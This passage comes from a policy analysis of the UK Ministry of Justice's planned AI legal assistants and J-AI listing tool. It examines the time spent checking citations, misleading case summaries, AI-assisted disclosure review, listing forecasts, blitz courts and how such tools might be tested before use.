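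Criminal law was among the models' weaker subjects. The best model passed 46% of the 57 questions that involved it, and the average model passed about a quarter. All the models did worse when they had to reconcile conflicting authorities. Questions about whether a rule was still good law were no harder than the rest, which suggests that outdated law is less of a problem than it was for 2024 products.

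An AI model, GPT 5.4, did the marking. It agreed with the majority view of three human experts 87% of the time, while the individual experts averaged 83%.

It is hard to say whether English results would be better or worse. England and Wales share one set of criminal courts, so a researcher rarely has to compare the laws of several states, a task on which most of the AI products lost marks in the 2025 comparison. But a model's general knowledge probably includes far more American law than English, and it may rely on that knowledge when its sources contain little on the question. The Ministry will have to run its own tests on English criminal questions to find out.

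### When checking uses up the time saved

An assistant saves time only if asking, reading and checking take less time than doing the research by hand. The calculation is simple:

*time saved = time by hand − time to ask and read − (number of citations × time to check each one)*

Suppose the question about the previous conviction would take the barrister two hours to answer by hand. Writing the question and reading the assistant's answer takes 15 minutes, which leaves 105 minutes for checking. The table shows how many minutes the barrister saves, with losses as negative numbers.

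| Citations in the answer | 5 minutes per check | 10 minutes per check | 15 minutes per check | Break-even time per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 75 | 45 | 15 | 17.5 minutes |
| 10 | 55 | 5 | −45 | 10.5 minutes |
| 20 | 5 | −95 | −195 | 5.25 minutes |

The two hours and the checking times are assumptions, since nobody seems to have published measurements of how long lawyers take to check AI research. The numbers of citations are more realistic. In *Legal Research Bench*, the lawyers' model answers averaged 6.2 sources and 536 words. Most AI models cited more sources and wrote longer answers, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaging about 2,300 words. A short answer with six well-chosen authorities could therefore save the barrister more time than a thorough one with 20.

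Easy questions leave less time for checking. If the research would take only half an hour by hand, the same 15 minutes of asking and reading leaves 15 minutes to check citations, or two and a half minutes for each of six. Hard questions offer the largest savings, but AI models get them wrong most often, and correcting errors also takes time. If checking ten citations at eight minutes each still leaves a saving of 25 minutes, but one answer in three needs another 45 minutes of research, the average saving falls to 10 minutes.

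Several things could improve these figures. Software can confirm almost instantly that a case exists, and it can show the relevant passage beside each claim so that the barrister doesn't have to search for it. A barrister who argues about previous convictions every week will recognise the main authorities and may need only a minute to check each one. The High Court's 2025 *Ayinde* judgment, on fake cases cited in court, makes it hard for barristers to justify checking only a sample of what they put before a judge.

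Bradley writes that AI has saved Furnival Chambers time and money, and that its barristers' first reactions to the Westlaw tool were very positive. He describes this feedback as anecdotal, and the chambers planned to gather firmer figures after six months.

Checking the citations in an answer also does not reveal authorities that the assistant missed. The barrister needs a separate search to find those. A half-hour search would take longer than the 25 minutes saved in the ten-citation example, even if every citation was correct.

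## How an AI assistant analyses case material

The Ministry of Justice also wants the assistants to do case analysis, which means working through the evidence in a particular case. The ministry did not define the term, but Scottish Legal News reported that officials expect the tools to act as "digital paralegals" that summarise documents and manage case files. As with legal research, the steps below are inferred from how similar software works.

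### What is in a case file and where it is kept

In the pub case, the police and prosecution might hold the following material.

| Material | Example | Does the defence get it? |
|---|---|---|
| Witness statements | Accounts from the injured man, a bartender and customers | Yes, if the prosecution relies on them |
| Police interview | The defendant's claim that he acted in self-defence | Yes |
| Phone data | Messages, photos and call logs from two phones | Only the parts used as evidence or disclosed |
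| Forensic and medical reports | DNA on a broken glass, a doctor's note on the wound | Yes, if the prosecution relies on them |
| Schedule of non-sensitive unused material | A list that includes CCTV from further down the street | The list, but not every item on it |
| Schedule of sensitive unused material | A list that includes an informant's name | No |

Every relevant item that the prosecution does not plan to use must go on one of the two schedules, according to the Home Office's *Modernising the Criminal Disclosure Regime* (2026), the government's July response on disclosure. The pub case is small, but Lammy says in the Ministry of Justice's *We are calling time on the justice system of the past* that a single case can involve tens of thousands of messages and images, as well as hours of video.

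Several computer systems hold this material. The police prepare the file on standard forms, and a new system called the Digital Case File will replace some of them. Prosecutors work in the Crown Prosecution Service's Case Management System, and many carry more than 100 active cases at once, according to the service's *Redesigning how prosecutors build indictments*. The prosecution serves the first outline of its case through HMCTS's Common Platform. Crown Court judges and barristers have read the trial papers in the Digital Case System for years. Full phone downloads generally stay with the police.

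The Ministry has not said whether the assistants would connect to any of these systems or work from documents that a lawyer uploads. Either way, an assistant can only analyse what it receives. A defence barrister's assistant would receive the schedule entry for the street CCTV, but not the footage.

### Four tasks

Before any analysis, software has to turn scanned pages, handwriting and recordings into text. If it misses the word "not" in a handwritten note, every later step will repeat the mistake.

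To summarise a file, a language model reads the documents and writes a shorter account, ideally with a link from each sentence to the page that supports it. A model can only take in a limited amount of text at once, so the software may split a very long file into parts, summarise each part and combine the summaries. Each round of summarising loses some detail, and the model may drop a fact before it reaches the document that makes the fact important. For example, a customer's remark that the defendant was holding his wrist might look trivial until a medical report 300 pages later describes a defensive injury.

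The assistant builds a chronology from material with a date or time, such as statements, call logs and CCTV. The model picks out each event, the people involved and the source. The software then puts the times into one format, merges duplicates and sorts the results into a table. Differences between clocks are a common source of error. Phone data often uses Coordinated Universal Time, which is an hour behind British time in summer, so a message logged at 22:40 was sent at 23:40 British time. If a fight started at 23:15, an assistant that missed the difference would place the message before the fight, and an angry reaction to the fight could look like a threat.

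To find contradictions, the assistant compares what different witnesses say about the same point, such as who threw the first punch. This is tedious for people because the number of comparisons grows quickly, from 66 pairs for 12 statements to 780 for 40. But two witnesses who saw different moments of a fight may appear to disagree when both are right, and the assistant may miss a contradiction that depends on inference, for example if one witness reports recognising a face across the room at 23:15 and another mentions that the lights had failed at 23:00.

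The assistant can list what is missing from a file by comparing it with a checklist for the offence and following up references inside the documents. If an officer's note records that a passer-by gave her name but the file has no statement from her, the assistant can flag the gap for a lawyer to pursue. It cannot find a gap that no document or checklist points to. Listing missing items may be the task that most directly affects delay, because having the list a month before trial might save some of the dates that courts lose when the prosecution is unprepared.

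### A true summary that misleads

Suppose the bartender gives a four-page statement. On the first page she says she saw the defendant hit the other man in the face with a glass. On the third page she explains she had been facing the till and turned round only when she heard shouting, so she did not see how the fight began.

An assistant summarises a bartender's evidence like this: "The bartender saw the defendant strike the complainant in the face with a glass. She was about three metres away and knew the defendant as a regular customer."

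Every word of the summary is accurate, but it leaves out that the bartender cannot contradict the defendant's claim that the other man attacked first. A prosecutor who relied on it might think the case stronger than it is. A defence solicitor might advise the client to plead guilty, or fail to prepare the most useful question to ask the bartender at trial.

A fabricated citation is easier to catch than an omission because the reader can look it up. Here, a careful lawyer could follow every link in the summary, find the matching words in the statement and conclude that the summary was sound. No link leads to the missing sentence, so the lawyer would have to read the statement to find it, which is the work the summary was supposed to save.

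For a full file, checking a summary for omissions takes much longer than checking the claims it makes. Suppose a summary makes 30 claims about 400 pages of evidence. At one minute per claim, a lawyer could check them all in half an hour. Reading all 400 pages to find what the summary left out, at one minute per page, would take nearly seven hours. These times are assumptions, but the time needed to check for omissions rises with the length of the file, however short the summary is.

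Better design can reduce the risk. In his review, Leveson recommended summaries built around standard questions. If one question covered what each witness did not see or was unsure about, the assistant would have to look for the bartender's caveat. The lawyer could also tell the assistant that the issue is self-defence and ask for every passage that bears on it, then read the main witnesses' statements in full. These steps don't help with an issue that nobody has thought of yet.

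### What the justice system has already tried

The most quoted result comes from an evaluation of HMCTS's knowledge retrieval assistant, the search tool for court staff. According to Bradley, the evaluation found that the tool helped staff digest information more quickly. This is weak evidence that AI helps with summarising case files, because public descriptions do not say that the tool searched case files. PA Consulting, which built the tool with Microsoft, and Solicitor News' *AI set to invade UK courts*, which credits the Ministry, describe the benefit in very similar terms, so they are probably repeating one official finding. HMCTS does not appear to have published the evaluation, or any figures for the time saved or the error rate.

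The government is also testing a tool closer to the planned assistants. Leveson had recommended using AI to summarise the initial details of the prosecution case for court staff. In July the government accepted this and said it was already piloting a tool for case summarisation and "early case triage", according to the Home Office. It said the tool was meant to support judicial decision-making, which goes further than helping staff with a first review. This may be one of the summarisation tools for judges that Sackman mentioned in September, as Rose reported. In July any expansion still depended on an evaluation, and no results seem to be public. The tool is probably separate from the assistants Lammy announced, whose trials had not begun by then.

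The CPS has tested AI on a simpler job. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Correspondence Drafting Tool* describes a system that fills in a draft letter with information from the Case Management System, which staff then correct. About 30 trained staff took part in the pilot, which combined the language model GPT-4 with fixed templates, as Government Transformation's *CPS trials AI tool to transform routine correspondence* reported. A letter uses a few known facts, so a checker can spot a missing one far more easily than in a summary of a whole file.

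The most useful published evaluation comes from outside the courts. Between May and December 2024, the Home Office ran small pilots of a tool that summarises asylum interview transcripts for the officials who decide the claims. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) found that the tool saved an average of 23 minutes per case. But 9% of the summaries were inaccurate or lacked references to the transcript, and the Home Office removed them from the pilot. An interview transcript is also easier to summarise than a Crown Court file, because it is a single document containing one person's account. Models have improved since 2024, so the error rate may now be lower, but the Ministry would need to measure omissions separately to know whether a Crown Court tool was safe.

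Such evaluations are rare. The Nuffield Foundation's study of the justice system focused on 45 AI tools, and only seven had any public evaluation data, according to Legal Futures.

### AI and the unused material

The government has gone furthest on disclosure. Methods designed for paper records cannot cope with the largest cases. *Disclosure in the Digital Age* (Fisher, 2025) reported that one Serious Fraud Office investigation held 48 million documents. Spending ten seconds on each would take a person more than 130,000 hours. Leveson has warned that prosecutors face "disaster" if they cannot use AI to review digital material, according to Law360's *Leveson Warns Justice System Faces Disaster Without AI* (2026).

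In its July response, the government promised three main changes to how the police and prosecutors work:

- It will amend the code of practice on disclosure to confirm that they may use technology to find relevant material and to identify what might have to go to the defence. The code will also make clear that they need not look at every item by hand.
- It will test technology that helps to write the schedules, and introduce it in phases.
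- It will allow "metadata schedules", which list files by properties such as date, sender and type, alongside written descriptions.

PoliceAI, the new national centre for AI in policing, will also pilot automatic summaries of digital material and hopes to extend them to all forces in 2027, according to the Home Office's *AI to speed up justice under major disclosure reforms*.

AI can sort material in several ways. In predictive coding, an established method, reviewers mark a sample of documents as relevant or not, and the software learns to rank the rest. Newer tools give a language model a description of the case and have it assess each document. With both methods, people read the documents near the top of the ranking and may never open the others.

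In *Paint by Numbers, Disclosure by Algorithm*, Eddison-Cook (2026), of the law firm Peters & Peters, reads the reforms as the first official approval for identifying material without any human review. Eddison-Cook argues that this is a bigger step than anything yet proposed for the courtroom, because disclosure exists to test whether the prosecution's account is complete. The government describes the technology more narrowly, as an aid to professional judgment, and promises human oversight, but it also accepts that some items will go unread.

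Errors in the unread pile are hard to detect. Suppose, as an invented example, that two phones contain 100,000 messages, and 200 of them should go to the defence. The software selects 5,000 for officers to read, including 190 of the 200. It has found 95% of the messages the defence should receive, but the other ten are among the 95,000 that nobody reads. One of those ten might be the injured man's admission that he started the fight. If an officer checks a random 1,000 of the unread messages, there is about a 90% chance that the sample will contain none of the ten.

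People reading 100,000 messages by hand would also miss some, perhaps more than ten. The fair comparison is between the software and tired officers with too little time, but the government's response contains no error rates for either.

Bias is another concern. Eddison-Cook points out that language models can pick up distortions from their training data, including past police records, and that a small change in the wording of a request can change the result. The police may also describe the case to the software in terms of their own theory. If they ask for messages about a planned attack, the results may leave out messages about the defendant being afraid. The government plans a protocol, shared by the agencies, to cover accuracy, bias monitoring and record-keeping, but had not written it by the time of its July response.

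The defence's ability to check the search is the least settled part of the reforms. Fisher wanted an officer to certify in each case that the technology had been set up and used properly. The agencies involved objected, and the government preferred to rely on assurance across each organisation. Such assurance would show that a tool generally works, but not that an officer used it well in the pub case. Leveson recommended letting the defence propose search terms and see the results, subject to the judge's decision. The government accepted the principle but said the details needed more work, partly because of concerns about cost and delay.

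Access to the software is unequal too. Some defence lawyers already use AI to analyse evidence, according to the Blavatnik School of Government's *United Kingdom*, but small legal aid firms may be unable to afford the tools or the expertise to challenge them. Fisher proposed giving defence firms licensed access to the tools that investigators buy. The July response does not promise this, but it commits to exploring a pilot of a special procedure for the most complex cases. Under Fisher's design for that procedure, the judge would oversee what the defence learned about the software and whether the defence could access it.

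The government replies that faster sorting should get relevant material to defendants sooner, so they can prepare earlier. It also plans to include defence representatives in a new forum on disclosure technology. Eddison-Cook welcomes this but notes that a place in the discussion does not give them technical expertise. Metadata schedules may also help by showing the defence what material exists.

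AI-written schedules could repeat the bartender problem at an earlier stage. The defence uses the descriptions on a schedule to decide what to ask for. If software describes a two-hour recording as "CCTV, High Street, no incident visible" and omits that it shows the injured man arguing with someone an hour earlier, the defence has little reason to request it. Improving the barrister's AI assistant would not help, because the assistant would never receive the recording.

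### Where the data would go and who could see it

The Ministry of Justice has not said where the assistants would process case material. Earlier tools suggest it may use a commercial cloud service. PA Consulting built the HMCTS search assistant on Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service. Ministry staff already have Microsoft's Copilot Chat, according to the Ministry's *AI Action Plan Explorer*, and the Ministry lists digesting case files among the uses of its staff AI assistants.

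A contract for such a service can keep the data in the UK, stop the supplier from training models on it and require deletion after a set time. Public chatbots may offer none of these protections. The Bar Council has warned barristers that a public tool may reuse what they type, which could expose confidential or legally privileged material, according to Law360's *Bar Council Flags AI Pitfalls After High Court Rebuke*. A private service may still store questions and answers in logs that the supplier's engineers or the department's administrators can open. The Ministry would have to decide who can open these logs before anyone uploaded a real case.

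HMCTS's principles for AI require systems to protect privacy in line with the law (O'Reilly, 2026, *Using artificial intelligence to improve justice services*). This is complicated in a criminal case because different people are allowed to see different parts of the file. If one assistant searched everything, a defence barrister's question about the first call to the police might bring up the informant's name from the sensitive schedule. The software therefore has to check each user's permissions before it searches, because a model that has read the name may reveal it indirectly.

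Even the police and the CPS cannot share everything freely. Fisher suggested considering a "data bubble" in which the police could send prosecutors unredacted files for charging decisions. The government replied that this would require unprecedented changes to the law, and chose to work on faster redaction instead. Most police forces now have AI tools for redacting text.

The defence has another reason for caution, because its questions to the assistant are as sensitive as its documents. A barrister who asks whether the client's account fits the CCTV footage reveals a possible weakness in the defence case. If the prosecution and defence used the same government-run assistant, the Ministry would have to stop each side from seeing the other's searches and logs, and stop its own officials from seeing either side's.

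## How the listing tool would find trial-ready cases and group similar hearings

The listing tool deals with the court's diary, so it needs much less of the case file than the assistants would. In the pub case, a listing officer needs to know whether the bartender can come to court that week, how many days the trial will take and how likely it is to start, but not whether she saw the first punch.

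### How courts list trials by hand

Lammy said in February that courts did their listing on "basic spreadsheets", and his written statement the same day mentioned pen and paper. According to HMCTS's *Scheduling and listing*, courts in general relied on paper diaries, disconnected spreadsheets and basic calendars before the agency introduced an online tool. Lammy's remarks suggest that the Crown Court still uses some of the older methods.

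Listing also depends on listing officers answering messages about dates from barristers' clerks, who manage barristers' diaries. The Criminal Bar Association's *Consultation Criminal Courts Listing CBA Response* (2026) says that officers at some courts are slow to reply, and that local rules on when witnesses and barristers may appear by video are sometimes inconsistent and confusing. These differences affect which trials go ahead, because a video link can allow a trial to keep its date when a witness cannot travel.

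Baroness Carr told a House of Lords committee in June that AI might eventually predict which cases will crack, either at the plea hearing or at trial, the Law Society Gazette reported. She added that good listing officers around the country were already doing this. An officer might also know that one prison's vans are usually late on Mondays, but software can use that knowledge only if somebody has recorded it.

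### Why courts list more trials than they can hear

To illustrate overlisting with invented numbers, suppose each trial has a 60% chance of going ahead on its date, independently of the others. If the court lists one trial in a courtroom, the room stands idle 40% of the time. If it lists two, the room is idle only when both fall through, which happens 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4). But both trials will be ready 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6), and the court then has to turn one away.

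| What the court lists in one room | Room idle | At least one ready trial turned away |
|---|---|---|
| One trial with a 60% chance | 40% | 0% |
| Two trials with a 60% chance each | 16% | 36% |
| Three trials with a 60% chance each | 6% | 65% |
| One trial with a 90% chance | 10% | 0% |

As the last row shows, if software could identify a trial with a 90% chance of going ahead, the court could list it alone. The courtroom would then be idle only 10% of the time, and nobody would be turned away.

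Idle courtrooms are easier to notice than wasted journeys to court. In the Judiciary of England and Wales' *SPJ speech to the CCIG conference* (2026), the Senior Presiding Judge, Lord Justice Green, told an allegory of a "happy judge" for whom everyone walks into court exactly when needed. The police officers, victims and experts among them may have waited outside for hours or even days. A court that judged its listing only by how busy its rooms were would keep adding trials and ignore this waiting.

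The 60% figure is slightly too high. In April to June 2026, 44% of trials were effective. Overlisting recently accounted for about a quarter of ineffective trials, or 6% to 7% of all trials, and many of these overlisted trials were presumably ready. So perhaps half of listed trials would go ahead if each had a courtroom.

The example also leaves out what happens to the other trials. A forecast sorts trials but doesn't make any of them more likely to be ready. If the average chance is 60% and half of the trials are at 90%, the other half must be at 30%, and the court has to hear those too. Pairing one of each would leave the room idle less often than pairing trials at random, and fewer ready trials would be turned away. But the room would still be idle 7% of the time (0.1 × 0.7), and the court would still have to send people home from a ready trial 27% of the time (0.9 × 0.3).

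The court would gain more if the tool also showed why a trial had a 30% chance of going ahead. If a medical report is missing, somebody can chase it, making the trial more likely to go ahead.

Sharing courtrooms also helps, and needs no AI. Suppose a court has ten rooms and 20 trials, each with a 60% chance of being ready. If the court assigns two trials to each room, an average of 1.6 rooms stand idle and 3.6 ready trials have no room. If any trial can use any room, the averages fall to about 0.2 rooms and 2.2 trials. Real courts cannot share so freely, because judges differ in which cases they can try and a long trial can occupy a room for weeks. Still, an evaluation of an AI tool should compare it with a well-run shared list, not only with the worst current practice.

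### What the National Listing Framework requires

Since October, courts have had to prioritise trials by what the framework calls the human impact of delay. The judge considers the seriousness of the offence, whether the defendant is in custody, whether anyone involved is a child or otherwise vulnerable, and how much delay would harm people's wellbeing or the quality of the evidence. Efficient use of courtrooms is a secondary factor. When the factors conflict, the court should ordinarily do what least harms the participants and the fairness of the case.

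The judge turns this assessment into a tier, which guides both the trial's priority and the kind of date it gets.

| Tier | Cases | Usual listing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any case involving a death, or a highly vulnerable victim, witness or defendant | Fixed Date |
| 2 | Cases that delay is likely to harm, including most sexual offences, and trials of more than five days | Fixed Date |
| 3 | Other cases that need evidence from members of the public | Flexible Date |
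| 4 | Cases that rest mainly on police or documentary evidence, or suit a shorter trial | Flexible Date |
| 5 to 7 | Cases for a High Court judge, terrorism cases and cases on the economic crime list | Fixed Date |

A court should give a Fixed Date only when it is highly confident a judge and courtroom will be free. A Flexible Date means the trial should start within a period of no more than a week. The court may still list several trials for the same space, but it must first weigh how likely each one is to fall through and what would happen to the people in a trial it could not reach. It must also tell the parties what kind of listing they have and try to identify in advance which case will proceed. If the court runs out of time for a Flexible Date trial, that trial should normally get a Fixed Date next.

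Under these rules, courts could use a listing tool at several points in the last month before a trial. When the court publishes the Advance List four weeks before trial, the tool could flag trials with unfinished preparation. Staff could take those flags to the Case Progression Meeting the following week, where the prosecution and the Witness Care Unit can explain or correct them. A final check before the Firm List, two weeks before trial, could show which trials still need a backup. A warning the day before trial would come too late to save most witnesses a journey or to prepare another case.

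Leveson had asked for rules that software could follow. His recommendation 92, which the Judiciary of England and Wales printed in full in its July response, calls for consistent terms and principles, a definitive list of priority factors, and an objective weighting for each factor.

The framework's standard terms help programmers, because courts may no longer call trials "floaters" or "backers" according to local habit. But its list of factors is open-ended, finishing with any other circumstance likely to increase the human impact of delay, and the factors have no numerical weights. The pub case depends on what customers remember, which points to Tier 2 and a Fixed Date, but a judge might decide that delay would do these witnesses no great harm and choose Tier 3 and a Flexible Date. Software could record either choice, but the framework has no formula for making it.

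That may be deliberate, since the Judiciary of England and Wales treats listing as a judicial function. The framework does let the Senior Presiding Judge require lawyers to supply listing information as structured data, with set fields such as a number of days or a yes/no answer. This power could matter more to the tool than the tiers, because a forecast depends on every court recording the same facts in the same way.

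### J-AI and the pilots at Preston and Isleworth

In his February speech, which the Ministry of Justice published, Lammy gave the listing tool a name, J-AI. He described three functions:

- flagging cases that may need action from the court to keep them moving
- estimating how long each case will take
- finding opportunities to list additional cases.

Lammy promised to begin a national rollout as soon as possible if the pilot succeeded. In his speech he presented J-AI as an assistant for judges, while in his statement to Parliament he emphasised giving listing officers better information about the length of cases. The two descriptions are compatible, since officers fill the lists under a judge's direction. Two days later, according to the Law Gazette, Sackman said she had tried the tool and that it "could really be game changing", but she gave no figures.

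Ministers say J-AI draws on technology that the National Health Service (NHS) already uses. They have not named the NHS product, but *AI Scheduling & Resource Management*, a page from the Ministry of Justice's Justice AI Unit, may describe the same model. It says hospitals have used AI to schedule surgical teams based on staff availability, operating theatre capacity and patients' priority, and that the software updates the schedule after cancellations. The page calls this a proven success but gives no results. It lists court hearings as a possible use and labels the work "Scan", which suggests an early stage. The page may therefore predate the pilots or describe a broader project.

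Experience with scheduling operating theatres may help more with estimating how long a trial will last than with predicting whether it will start. Courts and hospitals both have expensive rooms, scarce specialists and jobs of uncertain length. But a surgical team and its patient normally both want the operation to happen, while a defendant may benefit from delay. A trial can also end on the morning it is due to start if the defendant pleads guilty or the prosecution drops the charge.

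Shaun Yates (2026) argues more broadly in *Reviewing The Leveson Review Part II* that Leveson's idea of efficiency is muddled and that his optimism about AI in criminal justice is unjustified. The NHS comparison gives some support to that view, because ministers have cited it as a reason for confidence without publishing evidence that the results carry over to courts.

#### Is J-AI the tool announced in June?

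The listing tool in the June plan is probably J-AI, though no official source appears to confirm it. The Ministry of Justice's June release did not use that name or mention the two pilot courts. However, the June tool would find trial-ready cases, which is close to J-AI's task of flagging cases that need action, since both require software to check what is missing. The intended users are also the same, and none of the announcements clearly describes a second AI listing tool.

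When Lammy described J-AI in February, he did not list grouping similar hearings, the June tool's other function. The Ministry may have added it later, or it may be part of another product. In July the judiciary wrote of reviewing existing digital listing tools and introducing new ones, so the final system could also combine several programs.

#### What the pilots have shown

HMCTS does not appear to have published any results from Preston or Isleworth. In a written answer on 9 March, Sackman said HMCTS would judge the tool's success by whether it reduced administrative work, made listing faster and more consistent, cut listing errors and rework, and improved the use of court capacity, according to Parallel Parliament. HMCTS would also ask staff and judges whether they found the tool usable and had confidence in it.

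These measures are sensible, but none directly covers how long victims and defendants wait. The Nuffield Foundation found the same gap across the justice system, where evaluations of AI tools examined users' experience and relied on self-reported time savings.

Sackman's commitment to publish also applied only to the next stage. She said that if the work went ahead, HMCTS would design an evaluation to government research standards and would expect to publish it. HMCTS could therefore make its decision on the pilots without releasing their findings. In another answer that day, also on Parallel Parliament, she said that lessons from the two courts would shape the safeguards for any wider use, including ways to challenge and correct errors.

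The pilots' results will be hard to interpret because other changes overlap with them. The pilots had started by late February, the government lifted the limit on sitting days for the year starting in April, and the framework took effect in October. If Preston has fewer ineffective trials next spring than last spring, any of these changes could be the reason. HMCTS would need to compare the pilot courts with similar courts that had the same extra sitting days and rules but no AI.

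### How software could forecast a trial

The Ministry's announcements do not explain what kind of AI J-AI uses. Forecasts of this kind usually come from a statistical model trained on past cases with known outcomes. The model finds combinations of facts that went with a particular outcome and uses them to estimate that outcome's probability in each new case. A language model could extract facts from emails and case notes without making the forecast itself.

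At the plea hearing in the pub case, the judge orders the prosecution to serve the medical report by 1 March and the phone evidence by 15 March. Software can partly check whether the case is ready for trial by comparing those orders with what has arrived and listing what is late. Ordinary rules can do this without AI. A trained model could then estimate how much each gap matters. A report that is two weeks late may rarely stop a trial in such cases, while an unanswered request for phone evidence may often do so.

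Other obvious sources would be the certificates of readiness that lawyers file, witnesses' availability and the number of earlier postponements. The Judiciary of England and Wales' *Guidance for Practitioners* (2026) stresses that the framework relies on timely information and realistic estimates, and a tool would rely on them just as heavily.

Trial length suits statistics better, because courts can record how long each trial took. Suppose the lawyers in the pub case estimate three days. The software finds 200 earlier trials with the same charge, one defendant and a similar number of witnesses. Half finished within three days and 80% within four. The listing officer can see from these figures, but not from a single average, that starting another trial in that room on day four would be risky, while day five would be fairly safe. Baroness Carr has said that combining judges' expertise with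 court data could help predict which trials will run over or under schedule, and which may be ineffective (Carr (2026), in *Opening Remarks at CCIG Conference*). She thought tools might also identify priority cases for listing, but only in the longer term.

Late guilty pleas are harder to predict because they depend on what a defendant decides, often in private conversation with a lawyer. A model could use how often similar cases cracked, how strong the evidence seems and how far away the trial is. Timing matters because some defendants try to put off their trial, as Leveson notes in *Overview from Sir Brian Leveson*. They may plead guilty only when the trial is about to start and the witnesses have arrived.

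An overall accuracy figure could make such a forecast look better than it is. About 31% of trials crack, so software that always predicted "will not crack" would be right 69% of the time but useless. A more informative test is to count how many of the trials that the tool gave a 90% chance of going ahead actually did. If about nine in ten did, a listing officer can plan around the number. The tool must also find enough of these trials to make a difference, because a tool that gave every trial the average chance would pass the same kind of test and still be no help.

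The listing officer also needs to know why a score is low. Two trials might each have a 50% chance of going ahead, one because the prosecution is behind and the other because the defendant seems likely to plead guilty. The first needs a phone call to the CPS, while the second may need a backup trial listed behind it. If the tool showed only the percentage, the officer would have to work out the reason for each score.

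### Where the forecasts would go wrong

Missing or inconsistent records are the most immediate problem. Green said in his February speech that the criminal justice system had good data, but that it was incomplete, did not always cover what reformers needed and used different measures in different places. Suppose a trial is ineffective because a witness is absent. One court might record the absence as the reason, while another might record that the prosecution failed to warn the witness to attend. A model trained on both courts' records would treat differences in record-keeping as differences between cases. It would also treat a false certificate of readiness as true unless other data contradicted it.

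A model can also learn past delays as though they were normal. Developers could leave out data from 2022, the year of the barristers' strike, but long-standing delays are harder to remove. If trials at one court have long run a day over because prisoners arrive late, the tool will allow an extra day for each trial. The court then lists fewer trials, there is less pressure to fix the transport, and the next year's data appears to confirm the forecast.

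The framework also makes old data less reliable, because almost all the cases available for training went through the courts under earlier listing rules, with local terms and different kinds of dates. Each Crown Court centre must submit a draft plan for applying the new rules by about the start of April 2027 and publish the final version by about July. A model trained on the old cases may perform poorly until enough trials have finished under the new rules.

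Lawyers and defendants may also change their behaviour once they know how the tool works. If a certificate of readiness improves a trial's chance of keeping its date, lawyers have a reason to file one before they are ready. A defendant who wants delay could leave a form incomplete. Certificates would then be a less reliable sign of readiness than they were in the training data. HMCTS could limit this by checking certificates against other records and retraining the model regularly, but keeping the whole method secret would make the tool's mistakes harder for the parties to challenge.

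The court would notice if a trial the tool had marked as ready collapsed, but if the tool wrongly marked a trial as unready and the court gave the slot to another case, nobody would learn that the first trial would have gone ahead. During a pilot, HMCTS could check for this second kind of error by having listing officers schedule some trials without seeing the forecasts, then comparing the forecasts with what happened.

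The most serious risk is that courts come to favour the trials that are easiest to predict. A rape case with a traumatised complainant, contested phone evidence and an expert on each side has more people who might drop out than a case built on police body camera footage. If a court filled its rooms by choosing the highest readiness scores, the rape case would keep falling behind the other, which is the reverse of the framework's aim. The tool would be safer if judges settled priority first and officers used the forecasts only to choose between cases of similar priority, or to find out what a high-priority case still needed.

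### Grouping cases and "blitz courts"

Listing officers can already group similar cases for a blitz court by charge, because the charge is in the court's records. AI could group them more finely, for example by finding assault cases that each depend on one officer's evidence and body camera footage, have no outstanding disclosure and should take a day. The Ministry has not said how its tool would identify similar hearings.

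Grouping can save time even if no defendant changes a plea. The same prosecutor can prepare a batch of cases that raise the same legal points, and a judge does not have to switch between fraud and assault cases. Short cases are also easier to substitute for one another, so if the first trial on Tuesday cracks, the next can start that morning, provided its witnesses are on call.

The government also hopes for earlier guilty pleas. Lammy said that blitz courts help all parties make timely decisions, so that defendants who intend to plead guilty do so sooner. Irish Legal News' *England* reported that ministers expect this to reduce the court time lost when cases collapse at short notice. Blitz courts would likely have this effect because a defendant with a trial date three weeks away gains little by waiting, and a prosecutor who has to look at the file now may accept a plea to a lesser charge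 or drop a weak case.

London was to start in April 2026 with assaults on emergency workers, which led to more than 2,000 prosecutions in the capital last year. Judges would then consider other offences, such as drug possession and commercial burglary. Neither the judiciary's July response to Leveson nor the Ministry of Justice's October announcement about its response reports any results from these courts.

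When figures are published, a high rate of guilty pleas will not be enough to prove that the method works, because most Crown Court defendants plead guilty anyway and courts may choose cases for these lists because they expect them to finish quickly. A fair comparison would use similar cases that stayed in the ordinary list and compare both the number and timing of guilty pleas.

The framework allows something similar to a "blitz", though it doesn't use that word. A Resident Judge may set aside capacity for Short Trial Courts, which take short cases with a realistic prospect of ending without a full trial. These cases may be heard earlier than their tier would suggest, a deliberate exception to the principle of prioritising cases where delay does the most harm. Clearing ten quick cases could still help people in higher tiers, but only if the court uses the time saved to hear a long one.

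The same features that encourage guilty defendants to admit it early could also push innocent defendants to plead guilty. A defence solicitor with six clients in the same blitz week has less time for each. A defendant may see others pleading guilty all morning and conclude that the court expects the same of him. English courts also reduce sentences more for earlier guilty pleas, which adds to the pressure.

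The judiciary rejected another of Leveson's proposals because it thought the risk of undue pressure on defendants outweighed the possible benefits. Leveson wanted judges to tell defendants in nearly every case what sentence they would receive if they pleaded guilty, which judges now do only when the defence asks. The judiciary was not discussing blitz courts, and an early trial date puts less pressure on a defendant than an unrequested indication of sentence. An early date can also help an innocent defendant, who may otherwise spend months in prison or on bail waiting to be cleared.

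The tool would make the problem worse if it chose cases for a blitz court by predicting who would plead guilty. It could then put a defendant who denied the charge in a list designed to produce guilty pleas, because other people in similar cases had admitted theirs. Grouping cases by charge, type of evidence and expected length would avoid this and keep most of the practical benefit. Courts could also give each defendant a minimum time with a lawyer before the hearing, and monitor how many later apply to withdraw a guilty plea.

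## Testing the tools before they reach a courtroom

The Ministry of Justice promised in June to test the AI legal assistants in "highly controlled environments" before anyone used them in the Crown Court. "Controlled" could describe very different tests. Developers might run the software on invented cases, lawyers might use it on finished cases held on a secure system, or a few prosecutors might use it on ongoing cases under close supervision. Only the last could harm a defendant. The Ministry has not said which kind of test it plans, who would take part, how long the tests would last or how many mistakes it would accept.

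It did say the software must meet the high standard that judges and lawyers require, but not how they would set that standard. According to the July answer published by UK Parliament, the department's own senior AI, digital and technical leaders oversee its AI tools. These leaders should understand the software well, but they are probably also responsible for introducing it.

HMCTS will study whether the AI tool Justice Transcribe can meet the required accuracy standards for transcription in the Crown Court, according to Local Government Lawyer's *HMCTS to pilot AI transcription service for court records*. No comparable standard seems to exist for summaries of case files, so the Ministry will have to write one.

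### Will the AI Growth Lab test the assistants?

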